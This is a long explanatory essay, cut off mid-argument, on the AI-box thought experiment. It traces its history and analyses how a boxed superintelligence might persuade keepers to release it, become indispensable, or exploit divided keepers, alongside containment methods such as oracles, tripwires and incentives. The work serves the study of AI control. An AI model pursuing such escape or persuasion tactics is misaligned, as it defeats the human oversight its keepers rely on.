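# The AI in a box: a thought experiment in which a cleverer but poorer AI must win its way out

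## The setup and where it came from

The AI box is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence that thinks better than any human but controls almost nothing. The AI runs on a sealed computer with no network connection and no machinery to operate. Its only link to the outside is a text channel to a keeper, a person or group that owns the hardware and can open the box or switch the AI off. The AI wants to get out and can use only words to do so.

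People were arguing about scenes like this by the 1990s. The usual version dates from 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the argument up as a short dialogue and offered to act it out over a chat channel, playing the AI himself. LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, a reference entry on a forum that grew up around his writing, separates two problems that face anyone who builds a box: stopping the AI from acting on the world directly, and stopping it from convincing someone to let it out. The thought experiment is about the second problem, and people who pose it usually assume the locks are perfect. Release means that a keeper deliberately opens the box, as distinct from the AI escaping by breaking through the locks.

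The word "strong" is confusing here because it can refer to skill or to resources. Skill is how well a player chooses among the moves it has. Resources are everything else a player can use, such as hardware, physical access, allies and the right to refuse. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that thinks much better than any human in nearly every field, has more skill than its keeper but fewer resources while it is in the box. A person can therefore correctly call it both a strong AI and the weaker side. Neither the AI's intelligence nor the keeper's control of the plug is enough to settle who wins, because the thought experiment gives each side a different advantage.

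### Why anyone would build a box

The box is for builders who have made a powerful AI and cannot tell what it will do. If they knew that it was dangerous, they would do better to leave it off, and they would not need a box for an AI they knew was safe. They keep it in the box while they study it, and let it out if it convinces them that it is safe.

Some people also wanted to put the AI to work in the meantime. James Rogers argued on a mailing list in 2000 that a controlled and reasonably safe deployment was possible, since an AI has to obey the same physics and mathematics as everyone else. He proposed hard limits on the AI's resources until better safeguards existed. He thought a constrained AI would still be extraordinarily useful, and that the money and technology it produced could help move people off the planet before anyone released an unconstrained one.

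Both plans need a box with two openings. One is a channel, so that people can learn from the AI. The other is a door, because the builders mean to let the AI out one day if all goes well. Welding the door shut would make the keeper safer, but it would defeat the purpose of building the AI.

### Vinge's prisoner

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, dates the case against physical confinement to 1993. It also quotes a related argument from 1970, when the mathematician I. J. Good considered the suggestion that people could simply stand ready to cut the power. He thought this was too easy, because the machine could recommend its own operators and so influence who controlled the switch. Good concluded that people had better watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

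The 1993 argument comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) was answering Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat, but he believed that people could confine them physically or by rules and still examine and use their results. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, able to send only limited data to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

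A year has about 525,600 minutes, so a mind that runs a million times faster than its keeper gets through about 1.9 years of thought in one minute of the keeper's time. One second for the keeper is eleven and a half days for the AI, and one hour is 114 years. The years of planning that Vinge allowed his prisoner would take only minutes of the keeper's time.

But a keeper who types forty words a minute sends the prisoner only about twenty-one words a year by the prisoner's clock. The prisoner can spend most of a year on an answer while the keeper spends thirty seconds typing the next question, but it receives no more words for being fast, so it cannot learn quickly whether a line of talk is working. How much that matters depends on what the AI already has on its disk. Vinge asked readers to imagine the prisoner getting out but did not prove that it would. The scenario is convincing partly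 because readers are human and already know what human jailers are like. An AI that had never met anyone would have to work that out from scratch.

Vinge also considered speed the lesser of two advantages. He called a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity" and one that also thinks better "strong superhumanity". Both labels refer to skill, not to what the prisoner owns. He pointed out that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without arriving at one human insight. Vinge's prisoner is only the weak kind, an ordinary person with a lot of time, and he thought even that person would get out.

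In the story, the masters take the prisoner's advice because it is useful to them. Following it also sets the prisoner free, though no one has decided to do so. Over the next nine years, the people who took up the argument moved towards a stricter case in which the keeper knows exactly what is at stake and opens the box anyway.

Vinge spent less time on Drexler's other method, which was to build rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine plainly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would then favour the dangerous models. The same worry applies to boxes, and it came up again as soon as the argument reached the mailing lists.

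### The mailing lists, 1998 to 2001

The Extropians list, launched in 1991, was a mailing list for people who expected technology to remake human life. Its subscribers agreed to keep the early discussions private, as Muehlhauser notes, so the earliest surviving version of an argument there may not be the first. In a surviving thread from 9 December 1998, Brian Atkins (1998) asked whether anyone had discussed the secure containment of a superintelligent AI. Many people on the list seemed to think that it would break out whatever its keepers did, which he found a little far-fetched. He described a corporation that builds an AI to beat its rivals and locks it in a secure room, cut off from every other computer, with very strict procedures for the staff. He suggested that this should hold the AI, short of a silly television plot or some wild discovery in physics.

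Yudkowsky (1998) raised four objections. Even software designed for security has flaws, and a sufficiently intelligent system might find openings in the physics of its own hardware. The precautions would also slow the AI so badly that a less scrupulous group would build the same thing perhaps ten years earlier, which is Vinge's point about competition. Finally, he argued that the brain's defences against persuasion evolved against other humans, who attack in particular ways, and so have gaps elsewhere. An AI would need only one person to make the first opening. Some of this was speculative even by the standards of the list, but his underlying demand that nobody risk the planet on all of these things going right was easier to defend.

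Eleven minutes later, Dan Fabulich (1998) wrote that the danger was persuasion alone, rather than a superintelligence's ability to hack through any possible defence. The superintelligence would work out that it was in a box and that people could let it out, and then it would only have to convince a few of them.

Billy Brown, another member of the list, came up with six ways containment could fail, several of them social or legal, and remarked that this had taken him fifteen minutes and that he was only human. In his reply to the sealed-room idea, Brown (1998) asked what the AI was supposed to do in there. If it writes programs that no human can understand, somebody has to run them outside the vault, and if it gives advice on politics or the economy, somebody has to act on it. He thought an AI only somewhat above human level might produce something useful from inside, but that anything that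 came out of a full superintelligence would be a trap.

That concession means the dispute was partly about how large the gap in skill is, so a box that is useless against one AI may be sensible against another.

In October 2000, Fabulich (2000) replied to Rogers's plan for a constrained AI by turning Brown's question into a dilemma. He granted that builders could in principle leave the AI with no way to communicate, but then they would have built "a giant space heater" and might as well terminate it. If they did give it a way to communicate, he thought it would probably convince somebody eventually, especially if its arguments reached a wider public. He found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping the AI locked up for good while it begged for a little access, even just a monitored web browser.

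This dilemma leaves out the many options between silence and a web browser. A box that can answer only yes or no, for example, is useful but has little ability to persuade. Still, Fabulich had found the tradeoff that every later version has to make. The keeper can use the AI only through a communication channel, and the AI can influence the keeper through the same channel.

The next round took place in June 2001 on SL4, a mailing list about the consequences of superhuman AI, in a thread on whether an effective "AI jail" was possible. Jimmy Wales imagined that Yudkowsky had done his best to design a Friendly AI, one whose goals are good for people, but that nobody could be sure he had made no mistake. Wales would go into the box and talk to it for thirty minutes, carrying a gun to use on the processor but no key. The design is neat because the person who hears the AI's arguments is not the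 person who can act on them. Carl Feynman replied with a story in which the AI never asks for anything and the pressure to release it comes from its grateful visitors.

### Person1 and Person2

On 6 July 2002 Yudkowsky sent the Extropians list a message headed *AI-Box Experiments* (2002). It began with a short dialogue between two unnamed people, a tidied-up version of an old argument. He asked whether it sounded familiar, and to most of his readers it must have. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that the game came about the "Nth time" somebody suggested to him that an AI would do no harm if its makers kept it isolated in the computer. By the time he posted the dialogue, he had already played the game twice, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July.

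In the dialogue, Person1 proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to the original programmers, until they are sure it is safe. Person2 replies that this might work for an AI less clever than a human, but that a transhuman one (the older word for an AI above human level) would simply convince them to let it out. Securing the box would not prevent this, because "Humans are not secure." When Person1 cannot see how talk alone could make him do something he did not want to do, Person2 answers that the AI would make him want to do it. Person2 adds that a mind that thinks both faster and better than a human could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. "Faster and better" combines Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity.

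Person1 insists there is no chance that the AI could persuade him to let it out. Whatever it comes up with, he says, "I can always just say no." Person2 stops arguing and proposes a test. They will meet in a private chat channel for at least two hours, with Person2 as the AI and Person1 as the gatekeeper, and Person2 will pay ten dollars if he fails to talk his way out.

On his page for the game, Yudkowsky called both of the claims in dispute very strong. Person2 claims that a transhuman mind can take over a human mind through text. Person1 has made up his mind, and claims he cannot imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade him to let it out. Person1 is talking about what he is able to do, and he is right that nothing on a screen can take away his ability to type "no". Person2 is talking about what Person1 will want to do after two hours. The dispute depends on whether a resolution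 made in advance still holds once somebody very skilled has had time to argue against the reasons for it.

Person1 also changes his position halfway through, and Person2 doesn't challenge him. In Person1's first speech, the keeper is waiting for the AI to show that it is safe, so he has to listen and be open to a good argument. By the last speech, the keeper refuses whatever he hears. This makes him much harder to beat but useless for the job, since he would reject a safe AI as readily as a dangerous one and would have no reason to have a channel.

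### What the exercise was meant to refute

Michael Wiik, who was on the list, called the idea ridiculous. He asked what games under these rules would prove, given that the person playing the AI could lie, even about accepting the rules. Yudkowsky (2002), replying to Wiik the next day, said that cheating would not help, because the AI wins only if the gatekeeper announces that he let it out. Various people had been telling Yudkowsky that they would build an AI and hold it until it convinced them that it was Friendly. When he answered that the AI could get at the humans around it, whatever the digital and physical security, they would say that they could not imagine anything an AI could tell them that would convince them against their will. He wrote that "the point of the AI-Box experiment is to show that they are wrong."

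So the target was only the step from "I can't imagine it" to "it can't happen". Yudkowsky later objected that when people can't think of an argument that would convince them, they have searched for one and not found it yet, which is weak evidence that none exists. This seems right as far as it goes. Brown had also relied on his imagination, but in the opposite direction, when he took the six problems he could think of as a sign of many more that he couldn't.

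A game between two humans can be evidence about a real AI because the AI would be more skilled than the person playing it. If a human can persuade a determined keeper, a far better mind presumably can too. A human's failure shows only that the task was beyond a human. Yudkowsky did not mind if the contest was lopsided in either direction. When Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, suggested running the scene with his role-playing group, Yudkowsky (2002), in a message of 8 July, asked him to label the results as role-playing, because players of such games want both sides to have a fair chance. In the experiment, finding that the AI's side had no chance would have been a valid answer to the question.

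He also thought that a clear result would make better boxes pointless. Colin Hales had objected that an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box to begin with. Yudkowsky (2002) mostly agreed, but expected people to keep proposing larger boxes, such as a whole sealed laboratory, or an AI that learns about the outside world before it goes into the box. He thought neither would help if humans could not keep the AI in. Developers now do something like the second when they train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and only then decide what the models may access. An AI boxed this way would already know a good deal about jailers.

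Hal Finney was fascinated by the first two games, both of which Yudkowsky had won, but he wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been (Finney, 2002). They said they were firm, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and "just why did they want to keep the AI in the box?" The dialogue contains no answer. Person1 has resolved to keep the AI in the box and will gain ten dollars if he does, but he never mentions anything he fears the AI would do.

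## Why it is treated as a contest, and what each side brings to it

By 2002 most people on the lists were discussing the box as a contest. Yudkowsky and his opponents asked who would win, while a security engineer would ask whether the box is secure, list the ways it could fail, and fix them one at a time. A contest needs two sides that want different things, and Finney wanted to know what the keepers were defending.

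Treating the problem as a contest matters because an opponent can choose which weaknesses to exploit. An engineer can estimate how often traffic and wind will exceed a bridge's limits, but a boxed AI doesn't pick its arguments at random. If one argument in a million would persuade the keeper to let the AI out, their rarity protects him only if the AI can't find one. *Rich domain*, an entry on a website for AI alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), assumes an opponent that is smarter than people and could "exploit the tiniest loophole" in their reasoning about safety.

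Asking who wins also lets us use evidence from other contests between skill and resources, such as chess games in which the better player starts with fewer pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, the blogger titotal played a series of these games against a chess engine and then asked what they implied about a war between humanity and a rogue AI. The comparison is limited because chess players both see the whole board and can't bribe each other. As titotal points out, the real world has secrets, betrayals, new technology and far more possible strategies, all of which favour the more intelligent side.

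### Players, resources and ways to win

In the basic contest, the AI can type or stay silent, and the keeper can type, leave, switch the AI off or open the box.

| | Boxed AI | Keeper |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Thinks much better than any human | Ordinary human ability |
| Time | Long thought before each reply, if it runs fast | Decides when sessions start and stop |
| Information | What is on its disk and what the keeper types | Knowledge of the outside world and of how the AI was made |
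| Physical control | None | The hardware, the power and the door |
| Allies | Only people it wins over | Colleagues, outside experts, the law |
| Refusal | Can withhold useful answers | Can say no without giving a reason |

The keeper has more of nearly every resource, but resources help only if he uses them well. titotal found the same in chess, where an extra piece is worth less to a player who doesn't know how to use it. A keeper who thinks he is chatting with a helpful assistant has no reason to use his off switch. The human advantage in titotal's war scenario also depends on people discovering the rogue AI early.

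The AI wins if the keeper decides to release it. Yudkowsky specified that the keeper must have both the right and the physical ability to do so. A real AI might get out by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone", but he excluded that case unless the players agreed on it beforehand. A keeper could therefore win even if the AI got out another way.

It is harder to say when the keeper has won. In the game he wins when time runs out, but a real box has no time limit, so he could still lose later unless he erased the AI.

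### Skill needs information and room to act

In a small enough game, extra skill stops helping. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, gives the example of tic-tac-toe. A perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because people can play perfectly too.

A designer could also try to make the box a small game. An AI that gives ten yes-or-no answers has only 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a patient person could list them all. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* describes a line of research that takes this approach. The difficulty is cutting the AI's options so far that no clever strategy remains.

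The messages are easier to list than their effects, though, because each answer goes to a person who then acts on it. Arbital notes that every computer is part of the real world, which is a far more complicated game than any board game. It also imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They couldn't tell that it would work, because they wouldn't know the physics. A keeper who inspects the AI's proposals may likewise be able to read every word of a plan without seeing what it would do.

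The AI also has to work with missing facts. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits what any mind can predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations are good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical averages. Better measurement helps little. If errors grow tenfold every five days, for example, a measurement ten times as precise makes the forecast useful for only five more days.

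Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos may make parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control of a person. They treat the role of chaos in the whole brain as an open question. Even if they are right, the AI only needs to be released once, which requires much less than long-term control. They also accept that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict a particular outcome. An insurer can set its prices well without knowing which drivers will crash this year. Similarly, an AI that knew which approaches work on one person in fifty could make good use of that knowledge if it had enough tries.

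### Silence favours the keeper, and repetition favours the AI

The AI stays in the box if nothing happens, so the keeper wins the session by doing nothing, even if he can't follow the AI's argument or answer a single point. Person1 was relying on this when he said he could always say no.

Repetition works the other way. Suppose that the AI has a probability *p* of obtaining release in any one session, and that the sessions are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The keeper gets through *n* sessions with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one release is

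1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the AI has a 1% chance of getting out in each session, its chance of getting out at least once in 300 independent sessions is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th session. To keep the total risk over 300 sessions to 5%, the keeper would need to reduce the chance per session to about 1 in 5,850.

The AI has to persuade a keeper only once, so keepers have to refuse every time. Even if Person1 were right about 99% of afternoons, Fabulich could still be right that the AI would eventually convince somebody. Release may also be impossible to undo, since the AI could copy itself to other computers.

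The 95% depends heavily on the sessions being independent. Suppose instead that one keeper in a hundred is persuadable and gives way in the first session, while the other ninety-nine would never give way. The chance of release in the first session is still 1%, but it is also 1% after 300 sessions. So a 1% chance in the first session can lead to anything from 1% to 95% after 300, depending on whether any keeper might lapse or only certain keepers can be persuaded.

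Keepers can also learn. If the AI's chance of getting out starts at 1% and experience halves it after every session, the total risk never exceeds about 2%, however many sessions there are. A keeper has some chance of holding out forever only if the AI's chances shrink fast enough that their sum over all sessions is finite. The AI may also be learning about this particular keeper. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on confined AIs that only answer questions, proposes resetting the AI after each run, which prevents some kinds of long-term plan. The AI would then lose its memory of earlier conversations, while the keeper would still remember them.

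Phishing, a more ordinary contest, provides good data on repeated attempts. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,789 employees of a large healthcare organisation. About once a month for eight months, they received a simulated phishing email, a message meant to trick them into clicking a harmful link. In the first month 9.7% clicked, and by the end 56% had clicked at least once.

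Their figures also allow a rough check on whether clicks were independent from one email to the next. About 12.7% of recipients fell for the average email. If every employee had been equally likely to click each time, nearly two thirds would have clicked at least once. The actual share was somewhat lower, at 56%, because some people clicked repeatedly (25.9% did so at least twice) and others were harder to catch. Still, the result is much closer to independence than to a split between a few gullible people and a majority who never click. Ho and colleagues found that avoiding one email was a poor guide to avoiding the next.

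Groups that got a lesson after clicking a phishing link had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower, on average, than a group that got none. The choice of email mattered far more, with failure rates ranging from 1.8% for the least effective message to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. An attacker who can find out which message works gains much more than the defender gains from training. These rates don't apply to the AI in a box, because clicking a link takes only a moment's inattention, while releasing the AI is a deliberate act by someone who knows he is on guard.

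Builders can't easily measure *p* by testing, either. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of release is below 1% per session, they would need about 300 sessions in a row without a release. A keeper with a 1% chance of releasing the AI in each session would probably release it at some point in those 300. If the AI is dangerous, the test exposes the builders to the risk they are trying to measure.

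### More than one keeper

An obvious defence is to add keepers, but whether this helps depends on the rule for opening the box. If each keeper would give way with probability 0.2, a single keeper has a 20% chance of releasing the AI. With three keepers who decide independently, the chance falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%, if all three must agree, but rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, if any one of them can open the box alone.

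*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models the general form of the dangerous version, in which any one of several people can take an action alone. They all want what is best for everyone, and none is biased or under pressure, but each estimates the action's value with some random error. The person with the most optimistic estimate therefore decides for the group. If the action is harmful by an amount equal to one standard deviation of the errors, a single person wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, while a group of four has about an even chance of containing someone who does. Similarly, if each keeper of the box can act alone, honest disagreement about whether a dangerous AI is safe may lead one of them to release it before it has made any clever argument.

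Keepers who understand this should hold back. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how favourable a person's own estimate should be before they act. Someone deciding alone can act on any positive estimate, but the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two people and 1 with four. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which everyone must agree and so the most pessimistic person decides. A panel of keepers that had to be unanimous could hold a safe AI forever because one member misjudged it.

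People seem to correct for the first problem only partly. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants acted alone too often, even though others might have known more. They avoided this mistake when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high, because they didn't want sole responsibility for a disaster. That is encouraging for a small panel of keepers, though a boxed AI would have a strong incentive to tell each of them that someone else would be blamed.

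The 0.8% figure also assumes that the keepers fail independently. Software engineers once made the same assumption about backup programs, and Knight and Leveson tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote twenty-seven programs to the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. The researchers ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together. The researchers had suspected that people working separately would make the same mistakes because they find the same parts of a problem hard.

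Keepers with the same training and values may share a weak point, even if they never meet. In the extreme case, the AI has a 20% chance of finding an argument that persuades all three keepers, and otherwise it persuades none.

| Rule for release | Keepers decide independently | One argument moves all or none |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 20% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 20% |
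| Any one can open the box | 48.8% | 20% |

A shared weakness makes the strict rule twenty-five times worse, but it makes the loose rule safer because the AI no longer gets three separate chances. Any actual panel probably falls somewhere between the columns, and it would be hard to find out where. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures have to be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. A panel of three people would be even harder to test.

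Yudkowsky suggested several variants of the game with more than one keeper. In the most realistic one, each keeper is physically able to free the AI alone but is allowed to do so only if the others agree. The AI can talk to each keeper in secret, and the keeper can tell the others the truth about the conversation or lie. Many real organisations have a written rule that everyone must agree, so they think they are in the first row of the table, but they are in the third because anyone with a key can act alone.

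A strict rule also doesn't stop the risk from accumulating over repeated sessions. If each session has a 0.8% chance of release, 300 independent sessions give about a 91% chance of at least one release.

### Three contests that people confuse

People who disagree about the box are often picturing different contests. The simplest, which Person1 and Person2 were arguing about, is one conversation between the AI and one keeper. The relevant number there is the chance that the keeper releases the AI in a single session.

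The second is long guard duty, in which the AI talks to many keepers over months or years and the danger comes from how many chances it gets to persuade them. Staff get bored and quit, taking their experience with them. A newcomer may be as easy to persuade as the first keeper was on the first day, while the AI may have years of practice unless someone has reset it. Holding out for two hours therefore shows very little about this contest.

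In the third, a whole society decides how much to use the AI. There may be no keeper with sole authority and no moment of release. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that a boxed AI could become so important to the economy or society that people would not dare turn it off, whatever it did. A lone keeper can contain the AI by doing nothing, but a society that depends on its answers has to act to stop following them, so inaction no longer favours the human side. The AI could gain a great deal of influence this way without ever asking to leave, and a keeper who can't be persuaded to release it would not prevent this.

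### What the framing assumes

Calling this a contest assumes that the AI wants to get out. If it doesn't, it won't search for the keeper's weak point, and the arithmetic of repeated attempts no longer describes an attack. Builders would then do better to try to make an AI that never looks for a way out, and keep the box in case they fail. Some danger would remain. *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay on the limits of such designs, argues that a powerful AI that doesn't share human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". People might also release a dangerous AI that never asked to be let out, through the kind of honest mistake that Bostrom and colleagues describe.

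The framing also assumes that the two sides want opposite things. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a forum post that draws on examples from nature, argues that powerful agents with different goals usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. If that holds for the box, the two sides could bargain, with the AI trading good answers for more hardware or a later review of its case. But the agents in those examples are all powerful at the same time. A boxed AI has little power before release and perhaps a great deal afterwards, so the keeper could not enforce a bargain once the AI was out.

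The AI might also be safe, in which case the two sides' interests could coincide completely. Release would then be good for both, and the keeper would be making a mistake by refusing, even though he would win the contest. But a dangerous AI can say anything a safe one can, so the keeper can't tell from its words alone which one he has. He needs evidence that a dangerous AI couldn't fake, from tests or from inspecting how the system works. With such evidence, it would matter much less who is better at arguing.

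The phrase "the smarter side" doesn't make sense, because skill isn't a single quantity. Arbital notes that an AI can be less capable than people overall and still surprise them, because it searches among options that people have trouble with. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that ordinary people often beat superhuman systems when luck or some small asymmetry is on their side. An AI could be far better than every human at mathematics but only average at persuading a particular person through a narrow channel, which is the skill that matters in the box.

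## Arguments about who must win

Several writers have argued that a superintelligence would certainly or almost certainly talk its way out of a box. This is much harder to show than that it might, because the claim has to cover every keeper and every set of precautions, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Its defenders argue from what people would want a boxed AI for, from the weaknesses of human keepers, and from a theorem about computer programs. One objection is that a keeper who does nothing hasn't lost.

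### Useful answers are already a leak

The argument from usefulness runs like this:

1. People will keep an AI in a box only if they get something out of it.
2. Anything they get out of it has some effect on them.
3. A superintelligence that can affect people can get them to release it.
4. So a box worth having won't hold a superintelligence that wants to leave.

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, gave a careful version in 2010. He imagined builders creating the first advanced AIs inside a simulated world and watching how they behaved before giving them any access to the real one. He called the ideal case, in which nothing gets out of the simulation, a "leakproof singularity". The singularity is a runaway process in which AIs design better AIs. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy 2012), a survey of proposals for handling dangerous AI,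 quotes Chalmers's verdict that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless".

This resembles Fabulich's remark about the space heater, but Chalmers was stricter, because he counted watching as a leak. A keeper who never types to the AI still sees what it does in its simulated world, and this can change his mind. An AI that had read human texts could work out how its watchers think, then act in whatever way would get them to let it out. Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from getting in as well as out. The builders would not talk to the AI or give it information about people, and they would leave as few clues as possible that anyone had designed its world. Large language models do not meet this condition from the start, because their developers train them on human writing.

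The first two premises are hard to deny, but the third makes a big jump from the AI affecting people to the AI affecting them in the way it wants. A weather forecast affects people, but a forecaster who could report only "rain" or "no rain" would have trouble persuading anyone to open a bank vault. Suppose a keeper asks the AI only for proofs of theorems, runs each proof through a simple checking program, and reads only the program's verdict. He learns something valuable, and the AI can choose only whether each proof succeeds or fails. Some information still leaks out of this box, as Chalmers said it must, but it's hard to see how a list of verified theorems would persuade the keeper to do anything.

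Chalmers's conclusion was milder than his famous phrase suggests. He thought an AI far beyond human level would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. But he expected simulated worlds to contain early systems for a while, and he recommended such worlds as almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body.

### Feynman's grateful visitors

Carl Feynman's June 2001 story shows how an AI could get out of the box by giving useful answers, without clever manipulation. He was replying to Jimmy Wales's plan to visit the AI with a gun and no key. Feynman pointed out that a good jail for an AI must also be able to let it out, and that somebody has to decide when.

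In the story, everyone distrusts the AI, though it is always very nice and never asks to be let out. The first visitor leaves with stock tips that make him a billionaire, the second with advice that saves her marriage, and the third with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Another visitor gains spiritual insights and starts a mass movement, and the last leaves with the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia.

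Then the visitors start asking for things. The billionaire offers five billion dollars to let the AI run a mutual fund. The mathematician wants to collaborate with it on more theorems, and the pharmacologist wants to give it a brain scanner and a chemistry lab. The guru's followers plan a peaceful vigil on the owner's lawn until he lets them in. Feynman asked whether, even if the owner holds firm, his board of directors, the government, or the system administrator who walked off with a backup tape will too. Once loose, the AI soon controls billions of dollars and has the trust of thousands of people, which is fine while it stays nice, but nobody can do anything about it if it doesn't.

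Person1 answers that he can always say no, which is true, but in the story other people may take the decision away from him. The checking program wouldn't stop the AI either, because every gift is real. A checker would have confirmed the mathematician's proof, and the mathematician would have wanted the next one even more.

Still, the owner makes things easy for the AI by letting visitors ask about anything and keep whatever they get. If he had allowed only questions about mathematics, the crowd would have been a few mathematicians. Feynman's crowd also includes only people who have gained from the AI, but people who feared it might come too and demand that the owner destroy it.

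How the pressure would work out is a political question. A political scientist who commented on *Superintelligence 13*, a discussion page for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, complained that people who write about controlling AI keep saying "we". The commenter argued that real politics has many sides, and that even within one country, security agencies keep secrets from each other and compete for money, and some are more careful than others. These divisions make it harder for a crowd to get its way everywhere, but they also mean that an AI refused by a careful agency may find a less careful one that wants its help.

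### The keeper as the weak part

The next argument would apply even if nobody needed the AI for anything:

1. A box with a door is only as secure as the people who can open it.
2. People have weaknesses that a superintelligence could find and exploit by talking to them.
3. So a superintelligence that can talk to its keepers will get them to open the door.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, accepted something close to this. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of his book, quotes him as writing that "Human beings are not secure systems", especially against a superintelligent persuader. Person2 had said almost the same thing in 2002. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, went further and reported that researchers generally agreed nobody could keep such an AI confined.

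He offered little evidence for that consensus. He cited Vinge's prisoner, Chalmers's argument and Yudkowsky's role-played games. Vinge had asked readers to imagine an escape, and Chalmers had pointed to Yudkowsky's games in a footnote. Only the games, five in all, involved someone trying to talk his way out.

The argument also doesn't distinguish a keeper who is waiting for evidence that the AI is safe, as Person1 was at first, from one who isn't. The first kind is vulnerable by design, because a dangerous AI only has to fake that evidence convincingly. This is probably easy if the keeper judges by whether the AI seems sincere.

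The other kind of keeper has decided to refuse whatever he hears. Here the argument needs two further claims: that some sequence of words would change his mind, and that the AI can find it. Chalmers thought an AI far above human level could reverse-engineer human psychology and work out what to say. Greater intelligence would improve the AI's search for those words, but even a perfect understanding of the keeper might reveal that none exist. So the argument gives good reason to expect that many keepers would fail, but it doesn't show that all of them must.

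### Why its critics would still use a box

Doubts about keepers led these writers to treat the box as one precaution among several. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the Oracle AI, which does nothing in the world except answer questions. Most of the harm it could do would therefore have to pass through the people who read its answers. The three writers thought an oracle safer than an AI free to act, and that builders could add further safeguards, but they still found considerable challenges in controlling one.

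Bostrom's book divides the possible methods into two families. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection tries to give it goals that are good for people. Boxing belongs to the first family. As *Superintelligence 13* summarises the chapter, so do three other methods:

- Incentives make cooperation the AI's best option.
- Stunting limits its abilities or its information, although a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little.
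- Tripwires are tests that the AI doesn't know about, which shut it down if it crosses a line.

One of the incentives shows how much these methods depend on the AI's goals. Builders could make the AI discount future rewards so heavily that a long escape plan is never worth the risk of detection. If a reward loses half its value with each day of waiting, freedom in thirty days would have to be about a billion times better than today's reward for good behaviour before the AI would choose it. This works only if the AI really does value rewards this way, and builders who could reliably give it that preference would already have solved a good part of the problem of its goals. Bostrom also worried that an AI under such a scheme might not trust people to deliver the promised rewards.

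The reading-group page also suggests that even a box that works may only stall a superintelligence, and that another AI without such limits could overtake the boxed one as soon as somebody else was less careful. Its author then wonders whether this is too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or might help people reach a more stable situation. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defended a stricter confinement procedure on the similar grounds that it might delay the harm while people enjoyed some of the benefits.

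If a box only delays an AI's escape, its value depends on what people do in the meantime. The obvious use of the time is to work on the AI's goals, so that it would be safe even outside. Bostrom has said in a talk that builders should aim for an AI that shares human values and so does no harm when it escapes. According to a summary of his argument on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he held that either kind of control must be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to restrain.

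### The theorem about harm-checkers

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) tried to replace intuitions about persuasion with a proof. They assumed that somebody had defined harm perfectly in a programming language, and asked whether a computer could then check, before anyone let a program act, whether it would harm people.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a perfect halting-checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way.

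Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm-checker would also be a perfect halting-checker:

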